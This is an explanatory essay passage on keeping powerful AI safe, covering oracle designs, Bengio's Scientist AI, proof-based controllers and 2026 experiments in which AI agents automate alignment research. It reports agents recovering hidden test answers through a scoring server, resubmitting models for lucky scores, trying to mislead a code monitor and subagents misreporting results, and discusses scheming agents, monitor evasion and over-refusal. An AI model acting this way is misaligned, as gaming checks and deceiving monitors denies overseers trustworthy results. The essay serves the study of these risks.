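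The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a fixed list, and its designers make sure that no item on the list could lead to its release. People act on its choice and reward the oracle according to the result. If the list contains shares, for example, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the week's best performer and 0 for naming the worst. The reward must depend only on that one episode, because an oracle rewarded for later episodes too could give a series of answers that are dangerous together even though each is harmless alone. Publishing the answer also brings back the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts, since investors may bid up whichever share the oracle names. The design suits questions whose best answer doesn't change once people hear it.

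### What ten bits can carry

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among 1,000 such options carries just under 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). English text carries roughly one bit per character, so a 50,000-character research paper carries about 50,000 bits. An AI that could only pick answers from a 1,000-item list would have to answer about 5,000 questions to convey that paper. People can inspect all 1,000 items before asking anything, but they can't inspect every possible paper, because there are about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

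Splitting a large answer among several oracles may undo the protection that comes from limiting message length. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

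Ten bits can still be valuable. Suppose researchers have 1,000 proposals for alignment experiments, exactly one of which would lead to a breakthrough, and can run ten a year. If they tried them in random order, they would take about fifty years on average to reach the right one, while a good oracle could name it at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the project the oracle picks and one chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its pick does. However, the oracle can only choose from proposals already on the list.

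Even a one-bit answer can have high stakes. "Deploy" or "do not deploy" is a single bit, but a wrong answer about a powerful new model could be catastrophic. Limiting an AI to a fixed list of answers protects people only if they could tolerate the result of any answer on the list, which is not true of most verdicts on whether a system is safe.

The counterfactual oracle can give much more information, since people may ask it many questions in one episode. It suits forecasts that a machine can score, such as how far a piece of malicious software will spread or whether a model will fail a certain test after more training. It could also produce mathematical proofs, which a program can check. It is poorly suited to producing new alignment theory, because the automatic scoring system would have to recognise a good theory. Researchers might get round this by asking for the paper they would write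 after five more years of work. But if the answer were erased before anyone read it, they would have to do the five years' work to produce a paper to compare it with. The answer would also contain only what they would have found anyway, and they could not be sure that the future paper's author was human.

Both designs assume that the oracle pursues the reward its designers set. But training may instill a different goal, as the earlier example of the maze and the green arrow showed. Earning nothing for a published answer might not deter such an oracle from hiding a manipulative message in a long reply. The fixed list still limits it, because the list restricts the answers themselves. So the design that can deliver a whole research paper depends more on the oracle's goal.

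### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. The paper proposes training a system called Scientist AI, which would be intelligent but have very few affordances and never acquire goals.

It has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that might explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simpler and fit the data better. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true, allowing for all the theories that remain plausible. It keeps no memory between questions. It can also propose the experiment most likely to distinguish between rival theories, which people then carry out.

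Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to learn to explain why people wrote the text it is trained on. They fear that language models pick up human drives such as self-preservation by learning to continue text as people would. Given the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", Scientist AI would record that somebody wrote it and treat its truth as an open question. It would also treat lies and pleas for survival as facts to explain, so it would have no reason to imitate them.

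A theory might still contain a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory must be longer, and that each extra bit of description halves its prior probability, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" make it 1,024 times less likely. They also expect the agent to make the theory's predictions worse, but say this threat needs more research.

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 to develop the system. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Bengio wanted to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI laboratories would pay to train the system at the scale of the leading models.

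LawZero announced a formal safety case in July 2026, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), relies on a rule called consequence-invariance, under which training must never favour one version of the predictor because of what its answers bring about. The rule forbids rewarding the predictor for results in the world or choosing between saved versions by how well they did after release.

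Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group randomly initialised predictors by how far each falls short of the training objective, and define R as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many false assurances that fit together. If a plot needed thirty false assurances, and each independently had a 50% chance of arising by accident, all thirty would arise about once in a billion times. If training multiplied the share by no more than a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most about one in a million.

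These figures are only illustrative, and they depend mostly on the assumption of independence. A predictor that had learned to treat anything resembling routine maintenance as safe could give all thirty false assurances for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality but only argue that C and R are small. They also admit that a predictor might hold beliefs that its stated explanations never reveal.

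The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts or the safety of any agent that people build on top of the predictor. The paper states what separating claims from facts has to achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. It argues for a design and does not report experience with a trained system. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale with computing resources donated by Nvidia.

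LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems do. Under the rule in the safety case, the guardrail compares the odds of a particular harm if an answer is released with the odds if it is not, and blocks the answer when the difference in their logarithms exceeds a set limit. For example, a limit of 2 would block an answer that raised the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a difference of about 2.3. *AI Safety* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates what would happen, and a separate layer checks the estimate against fixed safety limits before allowing the installation.

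In that arrangement the agent acts on the network even though the predictor doesn't, so the combined system can be a high-opportunity deployment. Its safety depends on whether the predictor can foresee what the agent will do. Bengio accepts that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system. They think a pure predictor can help find out whether anyone could build such an agent safely, but they don't claim it could replace the agent.

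### A controller that comes with a proof

A proof requires less trust than a predictor's probabilities, because a short, well-understood program can check it even if it was extremely hard to find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio and colleagues, bases an approach on this. The approach needs a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether a proposed system meets that definition within the model.

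For the electrical grid from the first section, for example, engineers write a model of the power lines, generators and weather, probably with help from AI. Their specification requires a probability of at least 99.9 percent that, over a year, no town loses power for more than an hour. A powerful AI, isolated from the grid, then designs a controller and searches for a proof that it meets the specification. If the verifier accepts the proof, the engineers install the controller. While it runs, a monitor compares the grid with the model, and if the two diverge, a simpler, more cautious controller takes over.

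The powerful AI needs to read the model and the specification, and its only output is a controller with a proof. Only the controller gets authority over the grid, and it can be far less capable than the AI that designed it. This is a counterexample to the idea that valuable work always requires a highly capable system with wide freedom to act.

The proof covers only what is in the model. Suppose the controller meets its specification 99.9 percent of the time if the model is right, but there is a 5 percent chance that the model is wrong in some important way. Then the engineers can count on only about a 95 percent chance that the controller will meet its specification, however carefully the verifier checked the proof. They also have to find the model's errors themselves, and a model too large for people to write may be too large for them to review. If an untrusted AI wrote most of the model,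 the engineers have the same reason to distrust it as they had to distrust the controller.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a model good enough for the uses that matter most. Well-known equations describe power lines, but nobody has equations that predict how ministers will respond to a warning or what a rival laboratory will build next year. Researchers also have no agreed formal definition of harm to society or of unintended power-seeking. Defenders can reply that the model need not describe everything, because it can allow for a range of possibilities and engineers can confine the controller to conditions in which the model holds. This works well for grids and other machinery, but a system meant to restrain hostile people would need a model of those people.

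The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, took up the approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. Its original plan was to develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, build AI that could use them, and try the results in areas such as energy and transport. Success there could make infrastructure harder to attack and show companies a safer way to profit from AI, but it would not stop a developer who preferred to work without proofs.

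### Narrow models and enhanced people

An AI can be useful in science without knowing about ministers or rival laboratories. Programs that predict how proteins fold have already helped biologists a great deal. Bengio and colleagues note that most scientific investigations stay within one field, so a model that knows only that field might be enough. Such a model would have little ability to manipulate its users, though one that designs medicines might also be able to design poisons.

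Narrow models might also help with the plan that MIRI's leaders favoured in early 2024, which was to enhance people first and leave alignment to them. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* considers this plan for the case where neither people alone nor AIs as capable as the best human researchers could solve alignment. Enhanced people might have human-like values by default, whereas an AI that does the research is safe only if its developers have had at least some success in giving it such values.

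One route is embryo selection. Narrow models could help identify the genes that affect mental ability, and parents could use the results to choose among embryos. Another is whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. A narrow model could trace nerve cells through millions of microscope images, while people checked samples of its work and compared the simulated tissue with recordings from real tissue. Neither job requires the AI to have a network connection or any authority.

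The main drawback of enhancing or emulating human researchers is the time it would take. An embryo chosen tomorrow would not become a researcher for more than twenty years. If the United States paused AI development alone, it would lose its lead long before then, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Emulations would not need to grow up, and once one worked, people could copy it and run it faster, but building one would first require solving many difficult problems in neuroscience. Carlsmith supports careful and ethical work on enhancement, but he worries that it will require too much restraint from AI developers if AI advances quickly. He thinks it unwise to count on either emulation or a long pause. AI could help in a smaller way, he says, by producing evidence that the alignment problem is this hard, which might persuade people to accept the restraint.

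Emulation also brings back the problem of opportunity, because ten thousand copies of a brilliant researcher, thinking a hundred times faster than anyone else, could gain power if they wanted it. People would have more reason to trust them than to trust an AI with unfamiliar goals, but some humans seek power, and no one knows how living as an emulation would change a person. The early copies might also suffer, or be damaged in ways that nobody notices.

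### Why tools tend to become agents

Bengio and colleagues concede that a question-answering system is an indirect agent if people follow its answers. If several forecasts would each come true once published, the system could in effect determine the future by which one it gave. They propose asking the system about a world in which nobody sees its answer, an approach similar to the counterfactual oracle, and having a second copy judge whether publishing the answer would do harm. In the 2026 design, code that people can audit chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts.

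These measures deal with the system's incentives but do little about the influence of a source that everyone obeys, or about users who want an agent. Such a user can ask the system what an agent would do next, do it, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe this danger and say technical measures will not prevent it without law and regulation.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition makes a shift from tools to agents likely, because a company whose AI can act will beat one that waits for a person to approve every step. He also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. If he is right, a developer who removes a system's ability to act also makes the system less intelligent.

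The behaviour of companies so far fits the first half of this argument. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio admits most leading laboratories still favour autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. Earlier, in TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he said that people don't have to build agents to enjoy the benefits of AI. That may be true of society as a whole without helping a company that is losing customers. Bengio and colleagues accept that only worldwide coordination can end the race, and hope that a safe way to get many of the benefits would make an agreement easier. In a more recent interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he calls for companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. His alternative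 to agents therefore depends on some of the same restraint as MIRI's treaty.

Bengio and colleagues have a more technical reply to the second half, about intelligence. They would train a separate program to propose the experiment likely to be most informative, using outcomes that the predictor simulates, and people would run the experiment. The system would then get well-chosen data without acting for itself.

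Waiting for human approval slows short experiments proportionally more than long ones. An hour's wait adds about 0.3 percent to the time for a cell culture that takes two weeks to grow, but it makes each round of a five-minute computer test thirteen times as long. Many alignment experiments consist of training or testing another AI model, and the small ones can finish in minutes.

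## AI agents that run alignment experiments

In 2026 several research groups gave AI agents computing power and let them run experiments from start to finish without waiting for human approval. Such an agent has much more opportunity than an oracle, but much less than a pivotal act would require.

### Why people want to automate alignment research

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps developers build even more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next systems safe. He fears that the first loop will speed up while the second still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce. Suppose that making each new generation of AI safe takes 100 researcher-years and that the field has 200 suitable researchers. They would finish in six months, soon enough if a new generation appears every year. If AI shortens the gap between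 generations to one month, they would finish only a sixth of the work before the next generation arrives.

The alignment MVP is meant to keep the second loop going. Carlsmith takes the term from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who used it in 2022, and argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could therefore build an MVP first and have its help with the rest. An MVP may also let them build an aligned superintelligence that they couldn't build by themselves. This reasoning holds even if Yudkowsky is right that an AI able to do alignment research would be extremely dangerous, but in that case building the MVP would be nearly as hard as building an aligned superintelligence unaided.

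People can use an alignment MVP without handing everything over to it. They can read the agents' results as they arrive, without making them wait, and step in when they see a problem. Carlsmith lists many ways to fail besides poor evaluation and sabotage. Scheming systems may hold back good ideas, alignment is a young field with few examples to train on, and developers may not set aside enough time or computing power. He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or proof, and wants to automate it first because it could produce better tools for judging research that people cannot check by experiment.

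The plan depends on Carlsmith's "sweet spot", where AI is already useful for research but not yet too dangerous to use. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano predicts such a period. He expects AI to help in small ways, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time it can do that, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He adds that this doesn't solve the problem, since the same systems bring dangerous AI closer and may fail at alignment just as people have.

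### Nine agents on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike, described an early test of the idea in April 2026. Agents were given the open problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people will face in supervising AI cleverer than themselves. The teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had four billion.

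Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would reach 80 percent after training on correct answers, a student that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of judgements about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

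Each agent worked in its own sandbox, where it could train models. It could also read the other agents' findings and exchange code with them. It sent its answers to a remote server, which returned a score. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the sandbox, but the agents recovered some of them through the server. An agent submitted its answers twice, changing only one, and saw which version scored higher. Each pair of submissions revealed one correct answer, and the agents used this method on the five examples they were least sure about.

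The agents cheated in other ways too. One trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that happened to do best, and used it to train the next generation. On a separate task, where the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

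This makes 0.97 hard to take at face value, so the results on other data matter more. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and programming questions. A second idea worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, since they tried only one way of getting the larger model's judgements.

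People in the project proposed research directions, and the agents made faster progress when each began with a different one. People also chose the problem, built the scoring system and looked for cheating. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described proposing directions as "the only meaningful role a human played", but whether a high score reflected real progress depended on the other three jobs.

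### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a more practical task. The agents had to retrain small language models to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour:

- sycophancy: giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else
- jailbreaks: complying with a harmful request that someone has disguised
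- prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in a document or in a tool's output
- power seeking: taking covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage
- deception: contradicting its own beliefs when under pressure
- hallucination: making claims that the source material does not support
- social bias: letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes
- privacy violation: revealing or using personal information where it should not
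- reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty: answering confidently when it does not know

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and chooses a method.
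2. It writes a short paper describing the method. It does this before it has any results, so it cannot change its reasoning afterwards to fit them.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses test data, or that copies answers from the agent or from a larger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a powerful Nvidia chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

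The agents knew which tests the program would use but never saw the questions. For each test, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which gives uneven progress a lower score. A method that closes 80, 40 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 43 percent but a geometric mean of 32 percent. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

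The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on a separate test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then had another AI hold invented conversations with each model and rate its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The models were safer than before but still not safe. The rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception.

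The winning methods also lowered the model's instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction following, but their samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

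The choice of tests mattered a great deal. When a team of agents working on prompt injection had only one test to improve on, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. The same method did much worse on two tests the agents had not been given, closing 2 percent of the gap on one and widening it by 12 percent on the other.

A larger experiment had a similar problem. Twelve agents spent a week retraining a model with 32 billion parameters to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring version scored more than twice as well as the eventual winner, but it had become safer partly by refusing harmless requests, which made it less useful. Chen and colleagues had expected this and set a rule that automatically rejected versions that refused too much, which excluded this one and 68 others.

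### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

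Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people had to submit their ideas without trying them and never learned the results. The agents could run an experiment, see the score and change the method. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check. A researcher who had seen that result might well have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

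The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. If 150 people each toss a coin ten times, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one of them gets nine or more heads. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better, since they have more time and resources. The experiment shows that agents can search through far more methods than people can, at a very low price, but it is weak evidence about whether agents or people would do better under the same conditions.

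Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed human direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, because within about 20 attempts they had drifted towards the same few methods. Wen and colleagues found otherwise on their problem, so the value of human direction probably depends on the task. A large published literature already suggested where to start on the ten failures.

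### How often the agents cheated

Chen and colleagues checked the full record of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 (2.4 percent). In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

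The 2.4 percent figure includes only what the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or overfit the hidden tests. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so if that model had been scheming, the monitor might have hidden it too.

The written record still helped, because some agents stated in their reasoning that they planned to disguise a forbidden method, and the monitor could quote them. The lower rate of serious cheating may also be partly due to better design. Wen and colleagues' agents had unlimited access to a scoring server that leaked answers, while the later agents submitted a trained model and received only summary scores. Chen and colleagues gave the agents less access to scoring and still got useful research.

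### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

All of these tasks came with a score, but an alignment MVP would also have to work on questions for which nobody has written a test. The evidence there is less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review what the agents wrote. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its parameters, which matters for safety because those traits affect how the model behaves in new situations. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become unreliable.

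The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for GPUs, full control of a virtual machine, an email account and access to the open web. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing jobs and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help with the engineering only for one bug in the software that ran them. Most of the colleagues Kirgis surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

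The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up the most ambitious ideas within ten hours and spent most of the remaining time documenting what didn't work. Other AI systems that reviewed their drafts found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents used less than half of their $3,000.

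Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. Subagents, which the main agent started for smaller jobs, misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. The failures came from poor judgement about what to try next, which more access would probably not have fixed. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question had similar faults, although that system spent its money too quickly and had little left for writing the paper.

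Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But they published most of the material for others to judge, and the reviewers' complaints were specific. One pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found them unhelpful, and concluded that no such signal could work.

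Together with the other experiments, this supports a limited form of Christiano's prediction. AI can already speed up parts of alignment research without being able to take over the world. But the clearest successes are on problems where people had already decided what to measure. Carlsmith's alignment MVP would also have to match the best human researchers at making that decision.

### What the agents could do

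The three projects gave their agents quite different affordances.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, main experiments | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One problem with a numerical score | Ten failures with numerical scores | Two open research questions |
| Running code | Freely, inside a sandbox | Training only after a monitor approved the code | Freely, on a virtual machine |
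| Training models | One small open model | Open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters | Open models, using GPU credits |
| Open web | Not among the tools listed | Yes | Yes, with an email account |
| Resources | About $18,000 in total | One chip for about 30 minutes per method | $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits |
| Other agents | Shared findings and code | Shared findings and code | Subagents for smaller jobs |
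| Answers to the test | Withheld, but the agents recovered some | Withheld | None existed; the original papers were unpublished |
| Live users | None | None | None |

The open web seems to be the easiest of these to remove. Chen and colleagues repeated their sycophancy experiment under different restrictions. Without these restrictions, agents closed 23 percent of the distance to a perfect score. Agents that had a literature survey prepared in advance instead of web access closed 29 percent, and agents with neither the survey nor the web closed 21 percent. Agents that had the web but could not see one another's results closed 17 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than these differences, so the order may be due to chance. The results still suggest that stored literature can replace live web access for this kind of work.

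The web and email were more useful to Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which used them to get reviews from outside services. A laboratory could run a reviewing program inside the sandbox instead. The open connection also created a risk when one agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository. Anyone who found the token in a public repository could have used it.

The agents needed computing power but not control over money. A laboratory can assign each project a number of GPU-hours, as Chen and colleagues did, without giving the agent a means of payment. The agent can then at worst waste its quota, whereas with money it could also rent computers elsewhere, where its developers may not be watching.

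No project involved live users. Chen and colleagues had one model play the user in invented conversations, which worked for failures they already knew how to describe. They acknowledge that some failures may be too new or rare to have a test. Real use might reveal those failures, but the laboratory could collect the evidence from its ordinary products and pass it to the agents, without letting the agents experiment on the public.

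So far, the work has needed code, chips, literature, other agents' results and a way to get scores. None of these obviously requires a connection outside the laboratory. Research on how AI agents behave in a real company, or on failures that develop over weeks, might need more than these.

### The power to train other models

Permission to train models may be the most important item in the table, though it looks routine. Whoever trains a model influences how it behaves, and if a company releases that model, the influence spreads to every copy. A scheming agent would not need to escape its sandbox if it could give the next generation of models its own goals and wait for people to deploy them.

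Most of the models in these experiments posed no such danger, because they were small and the researchers wanted them only for testing. Chen and colleagues came closer to the real case when they had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on tests for ten alignment failures, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. It contained about 2,400 examples, hundreds of times fewer than some published training programmes used.

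If developers relied on this method, a weaker model would help set the values of a stronger one. That could be very useful, since people could start with a model they have good reason to trust and use it to help align stronger ones. It could also pass a fault from one model to the next. Chen and colleagues measured only ten failures, so a model could do well on all ten and still have an unwelcome goal that the tests don't cover. They also did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

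Still, an agent can be allowed to train a model without being allowed to release it. Sonnet 5 could write training data, but the researchers did not let it change the training method, and they decided what to do with the result. A person could read all 2,400 examples in 40 hours, at one minute each. This would catch crude tampering, though examples that look harmless individually may have an unexpected effect together. Developers can also train a second model on data from another source and compare the two.

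Whether letting an agent train models counts as high-opportunity deployment depends on what happens to the trained model. If researchers test it and delete it, the agent gains very little influence. If they publish the method and other people try it on their own models, the agent's influence is wider, but those people can inspect what they are using. If the model is deployed after passing only the agent's own tests, the agent has enough influence to do serious harm, even if it has never had internet access.

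The twelve agents in the week-long experiment had eight H100 chips each, 96 in total. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. An agent with that much hardware could run many copies of itself if it also had its own parameters, the files that make up the model. The laboratory can prevent this by keeping those files on other machines, and the agents can still do their work without access to them.

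### When developers withdraw access

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily withdrew some of their models' access after AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set. OpenAI paused work more than once, and in September it stopped its most capable models from using tools. Anthropic paused some evaluations and some training environments.

Models covered by a ban on tools can't do this kind of alignment research, because they can't run code to train or test anything. The ban also blocks safety tests that require the model to act, such as checking whether it will try to leave a sandbox. Developers then learn less about the systems they were worried about, at least until they can build a more secure test environment.

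A pause that covers only the strongest models slows automated alignment research without ending it. A model without tools can still suggest an experiment, write the code and interpret the results if a person runs the experiment, though the work then has to wait for that person again. Researchers can also use older models. Wen and colleagues got their results with Opus 4.6, and Sonnet 5 did useful work on a model more capable than itself. Anthropic has published the software that runs Chen and colleagues' agents, so researchers elsewhere can use it to align their own models.

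Developers can also restrict what a model can do instead of what it can access. Anthropic limited the ability of Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models, to do advanced AI research. As a result, Kirgis and colleagues could not use it in their experiment and had to ask for special access. Alignment research and capabilities research both consist largely of training and testing models, so a restriction aimed at one tends to limit the other too. The developer then has to decide whose work deserves an exception.

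## AI that judges whether a stronger system is safe

Somebody has to decide, from all the evidence together, whether the next model is safe to release. As AI agents run more of the alignment experiments that produce this evidence, developers will want AI's help in judging it. An AI needs few affordances for this, since it only has to read test results, perhaps along with the new model's parameters and the laboratory's plans for monitoring it, and write a report. But people may be unable to tell whether the report is right.

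### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a measurement improved. Much capabilities research is like this, and so was the work of the agents that retrained small models to reduce known failures. In normal science, like biology or physics, people ask less precise questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. Scientists have a good record of answering these questions, because they can run further experiments and check the mathematics.

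In conceptual research they can do neither before they need an answer, so they can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements persist far longer than in the sciences. The category depends on how people check the work, not how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He does count forecasts, since people have to evaluate them before the events happen.

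The decision to deploy a model rests partly on a forecast of this kind. Developers may support the decision with a safety case, an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Carlsmith thinks that writing one is at least partly conceptual work, because someone has to turn many different results into a single estimate of risk. The same is true for nuclear power and aircraft, but engineers in those fields can compare their estimates with decades of operating records. A reader of Carlsmith's essay made a similar point, that people can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures such as revenue but can judge alignment only by their own fallible opinion.

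When people can't evaluate a piece of work directly, they can look at where it came from. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still check its authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed it. Similarly, people can study how an AI behaves on tasks they can check, or examine its internal workings, and then estimate how far to trust it on the rest. But they usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to do honest work, and they may not have that reason with an AI.

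### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan for automating alignment research one generation at a time:

1. Developers build Agent 0, which can do experimental alignment research, and confirm that it is not scheming.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on aligning Agent 1, which is somewhat more capable.
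3. The researchers combine their evidence into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2.

In the early generations, people choose the research directions and write the assessments. Later, the agents invent methods and measures and write a growing share of the assessments, while people act like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

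The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, in which case the developers would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that the plan could also fail when no agent is scheming, because the assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong.

Their argument is about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some are easy to supervise. Anyone can say whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they would struggle to define one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special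 relativity in 1905. That delay did little harm, but a mistaken safety assessment might lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

It is hard to supervise an AI's decisions about which research to pursue or what an experiment implies about a model's future behaviour. If people train an agent on their own flawed judgements of such work, it will learn to satisfy those judgements. Suppose a model's papers contain 100 mistakes and reviewers can spot 80 of them. Training that removes those 80 improves the papers, but the reviewers will then find nothing wrong even though 20 mistakes remain.

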